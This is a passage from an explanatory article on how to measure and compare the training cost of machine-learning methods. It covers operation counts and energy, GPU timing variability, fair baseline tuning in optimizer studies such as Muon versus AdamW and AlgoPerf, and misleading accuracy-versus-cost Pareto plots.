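Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure of cost and limiting claims of efficiency to the exact set-up tested.

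In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated an earlier study of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image classifiers, on a newer GPU. They varied the shape of a layer while keeping the number of operations fixed, and the running time still changed. For some shapes, a layer with 150 channels ran faster than one with 100, despite needing more than twice as many operations. In one experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than layers with neighbouring channel counts.

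The earlier study proposed a formula that corrects the operation count for a layer's shape, using constants fitted to each GPU. On the newer GPU, its predictions were within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment but about 50% too low in another. Barba Roque and Cruz couldn't tell whether the new hardware or a difference in set-up caused the discrepancy, because the original paper didn't report its software library, its driver version or the data behind the fit, all of which others need to check a timing result properly.

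The number of trainable parameters is also an unreliable guide to training time. LoRA, a popular way to adapt a large model, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by more than 80% but the training time by only about 10%. The computer still has to run the whole frozen model and pass gradients back through much of it, and the added matrices create extra work. According to *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025), training with LoRA on an A100 sometimes took longer than updating all the parameters. LoRA may still be worth using because it saves memory.

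### Time and energy

Running time is a better guide to energy use than either count, but still a rough one. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) present ECOpt, a tool that searches for models that are both accurate and energy-efficient. They used it to search among small image classifiers on an A100 and measured how closely energy use correlated with other measures of resource use. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

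| Measure | Correlation with energy |
|---|---|
| Running time | 0.79 |
| Number of operations | 0.26 |
| Number of parameters | −0.12 |

All three figures are for inference, so they don't show how well running time predicts the energy used in training. With a correlation of 0.79, a straight-line relationship with time explains only about 62% of the variation in energy. That share may be too high, because the energy readings came from CodeCarbon, which calculates memory energy by multiplying running time by a constant.

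Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the operation count did badly because the smaller classifiers left much of the A100 unused. When they instead added layers to one simple network, parameters, operations, time and energy all rose together.

The same study shows that a more powerful machine isn't always faster or more efficient. A server with a small L4 GPU generated text faster than the A100 machine with the smaller language models. With GPT-2, the smallest model, a laptop without a separate GPU produced more text per joule than any of the machines that had one.

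A slower training run can also use less energy. Ahmed, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training on Low-Power Edge Devices*, trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. Without a power limit, their method took 4,170 seconds to reach the target accuracy on one dataset. With a 7 W limit, it took 4,607 seconds, 10% longer, but used less energy.

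A chip's clock speed affects its power more than its running time. The power used for computing is roughly proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock needs less voltage. If both fall by 10%, this power drops to 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73 of its former level, while the run takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as long. The energy used for computing therefore falls to 0.73 × 1.11 ≈ 0.81 of its former level. But the device also draws some power regardless of clock speed, which adds up to more energy over a longer run, so slowing the chip too far wastes energy.

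In the batch-size test by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, training with batches of 64 took longer than training with batches of 128 but used less energy.

A power limit can change which settings train fastest. Ahmed and colleagues compared batches of 8 and 32 images. The Jetson always processed a fixed number of images faster in batches of 32, but it needed 50% more images to reach 78% accuracy with them. With a limit of 7 W, training with batches of 32 still reached that accuracy first. With limits of 4.5 or 5 W, the larger batches forced the chip to run at a lower clock speed, and training with batches of 8 reached 78% first. Anyone who saw only the time per epoch would have chosen batches of 32 in all three cases.

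### Identical chips at different speeds

Even two chips of the same model can take different times to do the same work. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured this on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. The time for identical matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs of the same kind, depending on the chip model and the data centre. Across 1,000 repetitions of one multiplication on a typical GPU, the time varied by 1% to 6.5%. Heat is one important cause, because a GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot.

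In large training runs, the GPUs usually wait for the slowest one at each step. In one job on more than 64,000 GPUs, the median step took 19.3 seconds, but one step in twenty took 21.6 seconds or longer.

A researcher on a shared cluster usually can't choose which GPUs run a job. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites measurements from five clusters, where users who asked for four GPUs would have received a slower one between 22% and 50% of the time. *PAL* (2024) reports that slow GPUs stay slow, so repeating the job on the same GPUs doesn't average out the difference in speed. It also reports that the size of this difference depends on the program.

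Small devices seem to vary less. In *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025), time per epoch differed by 1% to 7.8% among devices of the same type.

On a large cluster, a claimed saving of 5% or 10% could come entirely from which individual GPUs were used, even if both papers report the same GPU model.

### How to time a comparison

A sound comparison controls as many of these factors as possible:

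1. Use the same physical machine for every method, including the same GPUs, software versions, numerical precision and power limit. Alternate between the methods, so that a machine that gradually heats up affects them all.
2. Make sure that the machine is otherwise idle. A job that uses only the CPU or disk can still slow down training on the GPU.
3. Discard the first steps as a warm-up, because they include one-off work such as allocating memory. Fernandez and colleagues ran each model 10 times before timing 100 runs, and Vellaisamy and colleagues used 50 and 150.
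4. Synchronise the timer with the GPU. The CPU sends work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result, so a simple timer can stop too early. The program should wait for the GPU to finish all its work before it reads the clock, both at the start and at the end.
5. Repeat the measurement. For the time per step, this means timing many steps. For the time to reach a target accuracy, it means repeating the whole training run with different random seeds.
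6. Report the number of runs and the spread, as for energy, and say whether the time includes data loading, evaluation and saving the model.

Measured times can differ greatly depending on whether the timer is synchronised, meaning that it waits for the GPU to finish. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran GPT-2 on an H200, the CPU took about 5 milliseconds to send the GPU its work, whether for 1 text or 16, while the GPU's computing time rose from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds. A timer that stopped once the CPU had sent everything would show almost no difference between 1 text and 16.

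How many repeats a study needs depends on what it measures. Times for single layers can be very stable: Barba Roque and Cruz averaged 2,000 runs per layer and found a spread at least a thousand times smaller than the measured times. Times to a target accuracy vary much more. When Ahmed and colleagues trained ResNet18 with five seeds and no power limit, the standard deviation was 16% to 18% of the average time, so comparing methods on a single run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

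A small spread shows only that a result is repeatable with those exact settings. The layers that ran 17% to 20% slower than their neighbours did so consistently, so more repeats would not have revealed that adding one channel could speed them up. Testing several batch sizes or model sizes would catch some of these effects and show whether one method is better at every size tested or only at the one originally chosen.

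If authors can't run an older method on their own machine because its code is missing or no longer works, they should report its published time separately, with the hardware and software used, and not calculate a speed-up from it. The same applies to tables that collect times from several papers. Reference system time, which converts each run to its expected time on one agreed machine, is a possible substitute, but neither it nor careful timing can correct for one method having been tuned more than another.

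## How can a reported speed-up come from the test and not from the method?

Even on one machine with careful timing, a flawed test can make a method look faster than it is. If the usual method (the baseline) takes ten hours to reach some level of quality and the new one takes five, the speed-up is 2×. A baseline that does worse than it should raises that figure. Authors may tune the baseline poorly, evaluate it before it has finished training, choose a target quality that favors the new method, leave tuning runs out of the total time, or report one lucky run.

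Much of the evidence comes from tests of optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and papers on newer optimizers have claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 3× over it.

### Poorly tuned baselines

An optimizer's most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Many papers copied AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned only the learning rate for a 100-million-parameter model, and AdamW trained up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore train twice as fast as AdamW with the copied learning rate without being any faster than AdamW with a tuned one.

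A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured how much of one reported speed-up came from shared settings. The method was a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as training goes on. Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts each layer's parameters together as a matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. The variant's speed-up was 1.52× with shared settings, but fell to 1.03× after Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version.

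The small remaining advantage seems real, since the variant did better in all four repeats. It also grew from 10% to 21% of the untuned gap as the models became eight times larger. But the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, and the larger sizes were run only once per setting.

Tuning matters so much because small differences in quality translate into large differences in computation. Researchers measure a language model's quality by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss L falls very slowly as computation C grows:

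L ∝ C^(−α), so ΔC/C ≈ −(1/α) × ΔL/L

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the exponent α relating loss to computation can be as low as 0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to a change of about 40% in computation. If poor settings leave the baseline's loss 2% too high, an equally good method will appear roughly 1.4× faster.

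A fair test requires tuning more than the learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW, including the batch size and the length of the warm-up. It also warns of the opposite bias, in which researchers test a new optimizer with settings chosen for AdamW.

### Baselines stopped in mid-schedule

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards zero on a schedule, and models tend to reach their best quality only at the end of it. Comparing a finished run with an unfinished one therefore favours the finished one.

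Suppose two methods each train for 100,000 steps and end with the same accuracy, but the new one takes eight hours and the baseline ten. The reported saving is two hours. After eight hours, the baseline has done only 80,000 steps, its learning rate is still fairly high, and its accuracy is lower. But with a schedule planned for 80,000 steps, it might have reached nearly the same accuracy in eight hours.

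*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this mistake in the original papers on four of the six methods it tested. It recommends giving every method the same budget, lowering the learning rate over the course of that budget, and comparing only the final models. If the budget is in hours, the learning-rate schedule should depend on hours too.

Comparing methods partway through training can also rank them incorrectly. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times while the learning rate falls.

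### Measuring the time to a target

Another approach is to fix a target quality and measure how long each method takes to reach it. This time depends on both the number of steps and the time per step. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) calculates training time by adding up the times of all steps. A method that halves the number of steps but doubles the time per step saves no time, although a chart of accuracy against steps would make it look twice as fast.

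DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers launched in 2017, helped popularize measuring how long a model takes to train to a set accuracy. One task was to train an image classifier until the correct label was among its top five guesses for 93% of the validation images. Entrants could change the model, software and hardware, so a fast time didn't show which change had helped.

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that followed in 2018, also times runs to a fixed quality. It mostly compares hardware and software systems, and its main division prescribes the model. Entrants run each task several times, and the score leaves out the fastest and slowest runs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a counterpart for comparing methods. It holds the hardware and models fixed and lets entrants change only the training algorithm.

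The choice of accuracy target can determine which method appears faster. Suppose method A reaches 90% accuracy in two hours and 92% in ten, while method B reaches 90% in four hours and 92% in six. A is twice as fast with a target of 90%, but B is about 1.7 times as fast with a target of 92%. Authors who have seen both sets of results can pick the target that favours their method.

Changing the target can change real rankings too. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report AlgoPerf results in which Muon came sixth. When they made every target 12% easier, it came first. The same percentage change affects tasks differently. With targets 10% easier, a baseline needed about 5% of its original time on an advertising task, but 75% on a language task.

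A fixed target can also bring back the schedule problem. *ARO* (2026), which presents another matrix-based optimizer, criticises tests in which the new optimizer finishes its learning-rate decay before the AdamW baseline does. Authors can avoid this by choosing the target in advance and tuning each method's schedule length to reach it.

### Lucky runs and runs that never succeed

The training time needed to reach a target varies with the random seed, and some runs may never reach it. Averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable method look fast.

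Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, propose counting the training steps needed to succeed with high probability, including failed attempts. They adapt a measure from genetic programming, in which computers evolve programs. If a run reaches the target within s steps with probability P, the number of independent runs R needed to get at least one success with probability z is:

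R = log(1 − z) ÷ log(1 − P)

The total effort is s × R. With z set at 99% and R rounded up, the measure works like this for three invented methods:

| Method | Steps per run | Runs that succeed | Runs needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50% | 7 | 7,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 90% | 2 | 6,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

A paper that showed only one lucky run each of A and B would report A as three times as fast, but A needs more steps than B when failed runs are counted. C gets an infinite score because none of its runs reach the target, however close they come.

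Researchers have to estimate P, the chance that a run succeeds, from a limited number of runs, and the estimate is unreliable when P is close to 0 or 1. A method that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in every one of 20 test runs, and its estimated effort would then wrongly be infinite. The measure also ignores how long each step takes, so it can't replace timing. Poli and Yilmaz tested it on 11 types of model and five standard classification datasets. They used the whole training set at every step, which is impractical for large models.

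### No Train No Gain

Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods meant to speed up the training of language models. Layer stacking starts with a shallow model and deepens it by copying its layers, while layer dropping randomly skips layers during training. Selective backprop and RHO loss choose which examples to learn from. Lion and Sophia are optimizers. The researchers used each method to train BERT with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and used all but the two example-selection methods to train T5, another language model.

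The runs took place on shared machines of varying speed, so the researchers converted them to Reference System Time (RST):

RST = number of steps × time per step on a reference machine

One study measured the time per step over 1,000 steps on one chosen GPU, then multiplied it by the number of steps in each run. If a step takes 0.25 seconds on that GPU, a run of 100,000 steps counts as 6.9 hours, whichever machine it ran on. This removes the effect of a slow or busy machine, but the resulting ranking of methods still applies only to the machine used for the timing.

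The table gives BERT's average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, and T5's average scores on a test of following instructions. Higher scores are better.

| Method | BERT, 6 hours | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | – | – |
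| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

With 24 hours of training, no method clearly beat the baseline. Layer stacking scored 1.1 points higher than the baseline on BERT, but the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs.

Layer stacking made T5 training more than twice as fast on a short budget. It scored 38.9 after six hours, while the baseline scored 38.3 after 12. With a 24-hour budget, the gain disappeared. A paper could honestly report either result, so a reported speed-up needs a stated budget.

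RHO loss and selective backprop spend extra time choosing examples, but this doesn't fully explain their results. In a separate test, Kaddour and colleagues ignored that time and gave all methods the same number of steps. RHO loss reached a slightly better loss than the baseline but a lower GLUE score, and selective backprop still brought no improvement. Sophia didn't beat AdamW either, even when its extra calculations weren't counted.

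All these runs used a single GPU for at most a day, so they don't rule out gains in larger runs. A re-test can also be unfair to the new method. Lion did very badly here, but Wen and colleagues later tested it on different models with thorough tuning and found it at most 5% slower than AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues searched for good settings, but they may not have found the best ones for Lion.

### The AlgoPerf competition

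*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition. Entrants submitted training algorithms for eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Every entry ran on eight V100 GPUs and had to reach a fixed target on each task within a time limit. Entrants could choose the batch size for each task but couldn't otherwise adapt their algorithm to individual tasks.

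The competition had two ways of dealing with tuning:

- **External tuning:** Each entry came with a range or list of settings that applied to all tasks. The organisers tried five settings on each task and counted only the fastest run. They repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median.
- **Self-tuning:** Each entry had to work without outside tuning. Any time it spent trying settings counted as training time, but it had three times the time limit. The organisers again took the median of five runs.

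In one competition, an entry had to reach the target in at least three of five repeats to count as successful. On one image task, the eventual winner and two other entries reached it in only one or two. Reporting only the best run would have made all three look successful.

Entries earned a higher final score by coming close to the fastest time on many tasks. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won under external tuning. It took about 28% less time than the baseline, a well-tuned NAdamW (a relative of AdamW), although it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning with about 8% less time than its baseline, which no other entry beat.

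These averages depend on how the organisers treated failures. To calculate the percentages, they assumed that an entry that missed a target would have reached it just after the time limit. By this measure, CASPR Adaptive ranked third, with a 24% saving, although it got a valid time on only four of the eight tasks. It came eighth in the official ranking, which gave no credit for failures.

Counting tuning time also made a large difference. One self-tuning entry tried three settings one after another and took 92% longer than the baseline, which used a single setting. Across the seven tasks that both winners completed, Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW. But it had five attempts at each task. If every attempt ran as long as the best one, it would have used nearly four times as much machine time as Schedule-Free AdamW.

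The 2026 round covered only self-tuning, with nine tasks and newer GPUs. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first and reached the target on six tasks. The second-placed entry was nominally a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix. Its new feature needed 500,000 steps to phase in fully, and no task lasted much more than 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each of several optimizers. They gave each a higher score the faster it reached the targets, using extrapolation in some cases.

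| Optimizer | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |

Muon is faster if the user can tune it for each task, but NAdamW is slightly faster if one setting has to work for every task. A claim that either is faster is therefore incomplete without the tuning budget.

### Claimed and measured speed-ups over AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using about 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter.

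They tuned the optimizers in three stages. On the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. They then tuned only the settings whose best values changed with model size or data. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the smaller ones.

The speed-up was calculated from a curve fitted to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. The curve gives an estimate of how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to match a model trained with the other optimizer on 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3×.

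| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | None of significance below 500 million parameters |

SOAP's original claim came closest to the measured result, and its developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. Sophia's developers also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling.

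At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better results on other tests. With the largest amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15% on these tests and Muon averaged 66.98%. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but that model size is well beyond those they tested.

These speed-ups are measured in tokens, not time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that good code can keep the extra time per step below 10% for matrix-based optimizers. If each step took 10% longer, a 1.1× speed-up in tokens would save no time.

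### Speed-ups that survive

The evidence of a real speed-up is strongest for matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, though researchers disagree about its size. Qiu and colleagues found that all three were consistently about 1.4× faster than well-tuned AdamW on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They argue that earlier gains shrank because researchers scaled up the settings incorrectly.

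Their method tunes each optimizer on a small model and then adjusts the learning rate and weight decay by formula as the model gets wider. When they applied a rule that works for AdamW to Muon, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. This could explain the low speed-up that Wen and colleagues found at a similar size after predicting Muon's settings from smaller models. But the two studies also differ in batch size and amount of data, so the explanation isn't certain.

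A year later, some of the same researchers again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). They then replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. This raised Muon's speed-up over AdamW, measured in tokens, to 1.2–1.3×, and the speed-up grew with longer training.

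In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens and found that both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. This counts against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters.

A method that needs less data may not need less time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks, using one A100 GPU. With equal data, Muon had a lower loss in every comparison. With equal training time, its average loss during training was about 20% lower on the image tasks but 3–7% higher on the language models. Muon's updates took up 56–70% of its training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW.

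That overhead comes from small models and unoptimised code. In larger models, other calculations take up more of the training time, and better code can split Muon's work across several GPUs. Distributed Shampoo's 28% saving in AlgoPerf is the stronger evidence of a gain in practice, because it includes all the optimizer's overheads and covers eight tasks.

### What fair tuning costs

Thorough tuning can use more energy than the experiments it is meant to make fair. Scoring one externally tuned AlgoPerf entry took an average of 3,469 hours on eight GPUs, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed average of 250 W per GPU, that is about 7,000 kWh before any overheads, almost 300 times the 24.3 kWh that Henderson and colleagues reported for all the experiments in their paper on energy reporting. AlgoPerf tried only five settings per repeat, having cut the number from 20 to save computing.

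Requiring every paper to tune every baseline fully would exclude many research groups and increase the emissions that reporting is supposed to reduce. But without such tuning, readers can't tell whether a modest speed-up comes from the method.

A small, equal tuning budget is a reasonable compromise. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer and calculated how much worse the result would be, on average, with fewer random tries:

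| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% worse | 13.66% worse |
| 5 | 0.42% worse | 1.69% worse |
| 10 | 0.09% worse | 0.67% worse |

Trying five settings captured most of the benefit for both. This depends on having a sensible range to choose from, and these ranges came from earlier rounds of tuning. Plotting quality against the number of settings tried would show readers which method is better for their budget.

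Tuning on small models takes even less compute. Xin did the whole Muon study, with 81 completed runs, on a single low-power T4 GPU. But the best settings change with model size. When Xin used the two smaller models to predict the best settings for the largest, the predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Both methods lost some quality as a result, so the errors partly cancelled out, and the measured gap between the methods would have been 0.0045 bits per byte (a measure of loss) instead of 0.0051.

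Researchers can also avoid repeating the search for good baseline settings. Wen and colleagues published their best settings, code and training records, so others working with similar models can start from a tuned AdamW.

Authors should report the time and energy used for tuning separately for each method, because tuning may cancel out the saving. Suppose a new method uses 20% less energy per run but needs ten more tuning runs than the baseline, each using as much energy as one baseline run. It starts to save energy only after 50 full training runs. A company that retrains a model every day would make up for the extra tuning within two months, but a researcher who trains the model once would use far more energy than with the baseline.

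## How is an accuracy-versus-cost plot built, and how can it mislead?

An accuracy-versus-cost plot has a resource used in training, such as energy, on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a point for each trained model. Accurate models that use little of the resource appear towards the top left. Researchers use these plots to argue that a method is worth the resources it uses, or that it saves a lot of energy for a small loss of accuracy. The table shows five invented methods and the energy each uses in training.

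| Method | Energy (kWh) | Accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80% | – |
| B | 1.0 | 84% | – |
| C | 1.2 | 83.5% | B |
| D | 4.0 | 86% | – |
| E | 5.0 | 85.5% | D |

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it uses less energy and is more accurate, and D dominates E for the same reason. The methods that no other method dominates make up the Pareto front, which here is A, B and D.

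Someone who cares only about energy and accuracy has no reason to choose C or E. The choice among A, B and D depends on what that person needs. B is the best choice with a limit of 2 kWh, and D is the best choice if accuracy must be at least 85%.

### Small errors can change the front

C misses the front by only 0.2 kWh and half a percentage point. If its energy reading were 25% too low, C would appear to use 0.9 kWh, less than B, and would join the front. Errors of 10% in opposite directions would also put C on the front, since C would then appear to use 1.08 kWh and B 1.10 kWh.

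Noise in the accuracy figures can also change which points are on the front. If C scored half a point higher, it would tie with B, and B would still dominate it by using less energy. If B also scored half a point lower, C would lead by 84% to 83.5% and both would be on the front.

Noise of this size is normal. For a model that is 84% accurate on 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.37 points. Testing both methods on the same images removes some of this noise, but differences between random seeds add more. If the standard deviation were 10% for energy readings and half a point for accuracies, repeating the whole comparison would put C on the front nearly a third of the time.

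Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, provide real examples. They measured the energy that 13 language models used to answer medical questions, before and after fine-tuning (further training, here on medical questions). Nine of the 26 versions are on the front. The original Qwen3-4B is not, and only one version dominates it:

| Original model | Energy (kWh) | Accuracy | On the front? |
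|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.038 | 69.6% | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.040 | 68.6% | No |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, and the energy figures come from CodeCarbon, so the data can't clearly separate the two. Qwen3-0.6B made it onto the front by an equally small margin, using about 1% less energy than Llama-3.2-3B, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

A front based on single runs also tends to favour lucky results, because a method is more likely to reach the front when measurement error is in its favour. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten runs with different seeds and a 95% confidence interval for each comparison. Ten runs are too expensive for large models, but authors can still show the likely measurement error as bars around each point.

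Papers on efficient methods often claim the same accuracy at a lower cost. A statistical test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the accuracies are the same, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Krishnamachari advises authors to decide before the experiment how large a loss of accuracy they would accept. If that margin is 1 point, the whole confidence interval for the efficient method's accuracy minus the baseline's has to lie above −1 point.

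### One point per method

Most methods can run at several sizes or for different lengths of time, so a single point shows only one of many possible trade-offs. If a larger version of B reached 86.2% with 3 kWh, for example, it would dominate D, but a plot with only the standard version of B would not show this.

Something similar happened in a comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance is not All You Need*. They trained three image classifiers on a tenth of the ImageNet dataset, using the "base" version of each. All three were on the front, since each step up in energy brought higher accuracy. They also trained a smaller version of GcViT, but reported it in a separate table:

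| Model | Energy (kWh) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.73 | 70.3% |
| SwinTransformer | 1.13 | 84.3% |
| GcViT, base | 1.43 | 90.4% |
| GcViT, tiny | 0.46 | 89.0% |

The tiny GcViT dominates both EfficientNet and SwinTransformer. With one point per design, GcViT looks like the resource-intensive option, but adding the tiny version makes it look like the best design at either end of the range. Adding smaller versions of the other two designs might change the comparison again.

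Krishnamachari therefore recommends varying a setting such as model size, joining each method's points into a curve, and comparing the curves. This also makes it harder for authors to pick only the setting that makes their method look best. If the setting is training length, each point needs its own finished run with its own learning-rate schedule.

### The choice of cost

Authors can also make a method look better, perhaps without realising it, by choosing a favourable measure of cost. Dehghani and colleagues showed that different measures can rank the same methods differently.

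*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and plotted their accuracy against both token use and dollar cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto front in three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but in only one when measured by dollars, presumably because each of its tokens cost more. Token counts are a better guide to how efficiently a model works, and dollars to what a user pays. Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was much more expensive to run than the April 2024 version.

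Bartoldson and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against several cost measures, with a separate set of curves for each, and keeping the hardware and other conditions the same. This makes selective reporting harder, but different methods may come out best on different measures. Krishnamachari advises choosing the main measure before the experiment, which leaves authors less freedom to pick the plot they like best.

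The cost axis may also be incomplete. Sudhi and colleagues counted only the energy used to answer the test questions, not to fine-tune the models, though they acknowledge that fine-tuning should count too. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B took 2.75 kWh, about 31 times as much as one pass through the test questions.

Five of the nine versions on the published front are fine-tuned. If each version's energy included its fine-tuning and one pass through the questions, three of those five would drop off. The original Qwen3-14B and the fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B would replace them, although the published front contains no Gemma model.

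With enough use, fine-tuning can save more energy than it takes. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B is almost as accurate as the original Qwen3-14B (74.2% against 74.7%) and uses 0.023 kWh less per pass. Its fine-tuning took 1.07 kWh, so it starts to save energy overall after about 47 passes. Anyone who combines training and use in one plot needs to state how much use they assume.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

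Each centimetre adds the same amount of cost on a linear axis, but multiplies the cost by the same factor on a logarithmic axis. Logarithmic axes are useful when costs range from 0.1 to 1,000 kWh, because a linear axis would squeeze all the low-energy methods against the left edge. A 25% error also has the same width everywhere on a logarithmic axis.

However, a logarithmic axis can hide how quickly the energy needed for each extra point of accuracy rises. Going from A to B gains 4 points for 0.5 kWh, while going from B to D gains 2 points for 3 kWh, so each extra kilowatt-hour adds a twelfth as much accuracy on the second step. The slope of the plot falls by that factor of 12 on a linear axis, but only by a factor of 4 on a logarithmic one.

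Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses how plots of accuracy against the computing a model uses to answer questions can mislead. When the computing axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each further point of accuracy multiplies the computing required by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress.

Forethought gives the example of a plot of results for o1 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2024, on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. o3 scored much higher, but its low-compute version used more than ten times as much computing as the low-compute version of o1, and its high-compute version used more than 1,000 times as much. Since the plot had no results for the two models at the same cost, readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more computing. Forethought recommends that the curves in such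 a plot cover overlapping ranges of cost.

It also argues that a steeper curve or a higher ceiling is better evidence of progress than a curve shifted to the left, which only cuts the cost by a constant factor. But many papers on efficient training claim a constant-factor saving, and a shift to the left is the right evidence for that claim.

### Lines between points

Many plots join the points on the front with straight lines. The line from B to D passes through 84.7% at 2 kWh, although nobody has trained a model that achieves this. Among the available results, the highest accuracy for 2 kWh or less is still B's 84%. A staircase line, which stays flat from each point until the next one on the front, shows this correctly.

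Straight lines between points can make sense when the plot shows the cost of using a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* draws them because a user can randomly assign, say, 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another, which gives an average cost and accuracy on the line between the two. This doesn't work for training costs. Someone who wants to mix A and D has to train both, which takes 4.5 kWh, and splitting the questions equally between them gives 83% accuracy. B alone is more accurate and takes less than a quarter of the energy to train.

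Straight lines can also hide good options. Suppose another method, F, uses 3 kWh and reaches 84.5%. No method dominates F, so it belongs on the front. But if the front must bulge outwards, as it must in *AI Agents That Matter*, F would be left out because it lies below the line from B to D. For someone with a limit of 3.5 kWh, F is the most accurate choice.

### Missing baselines and borrowed costs

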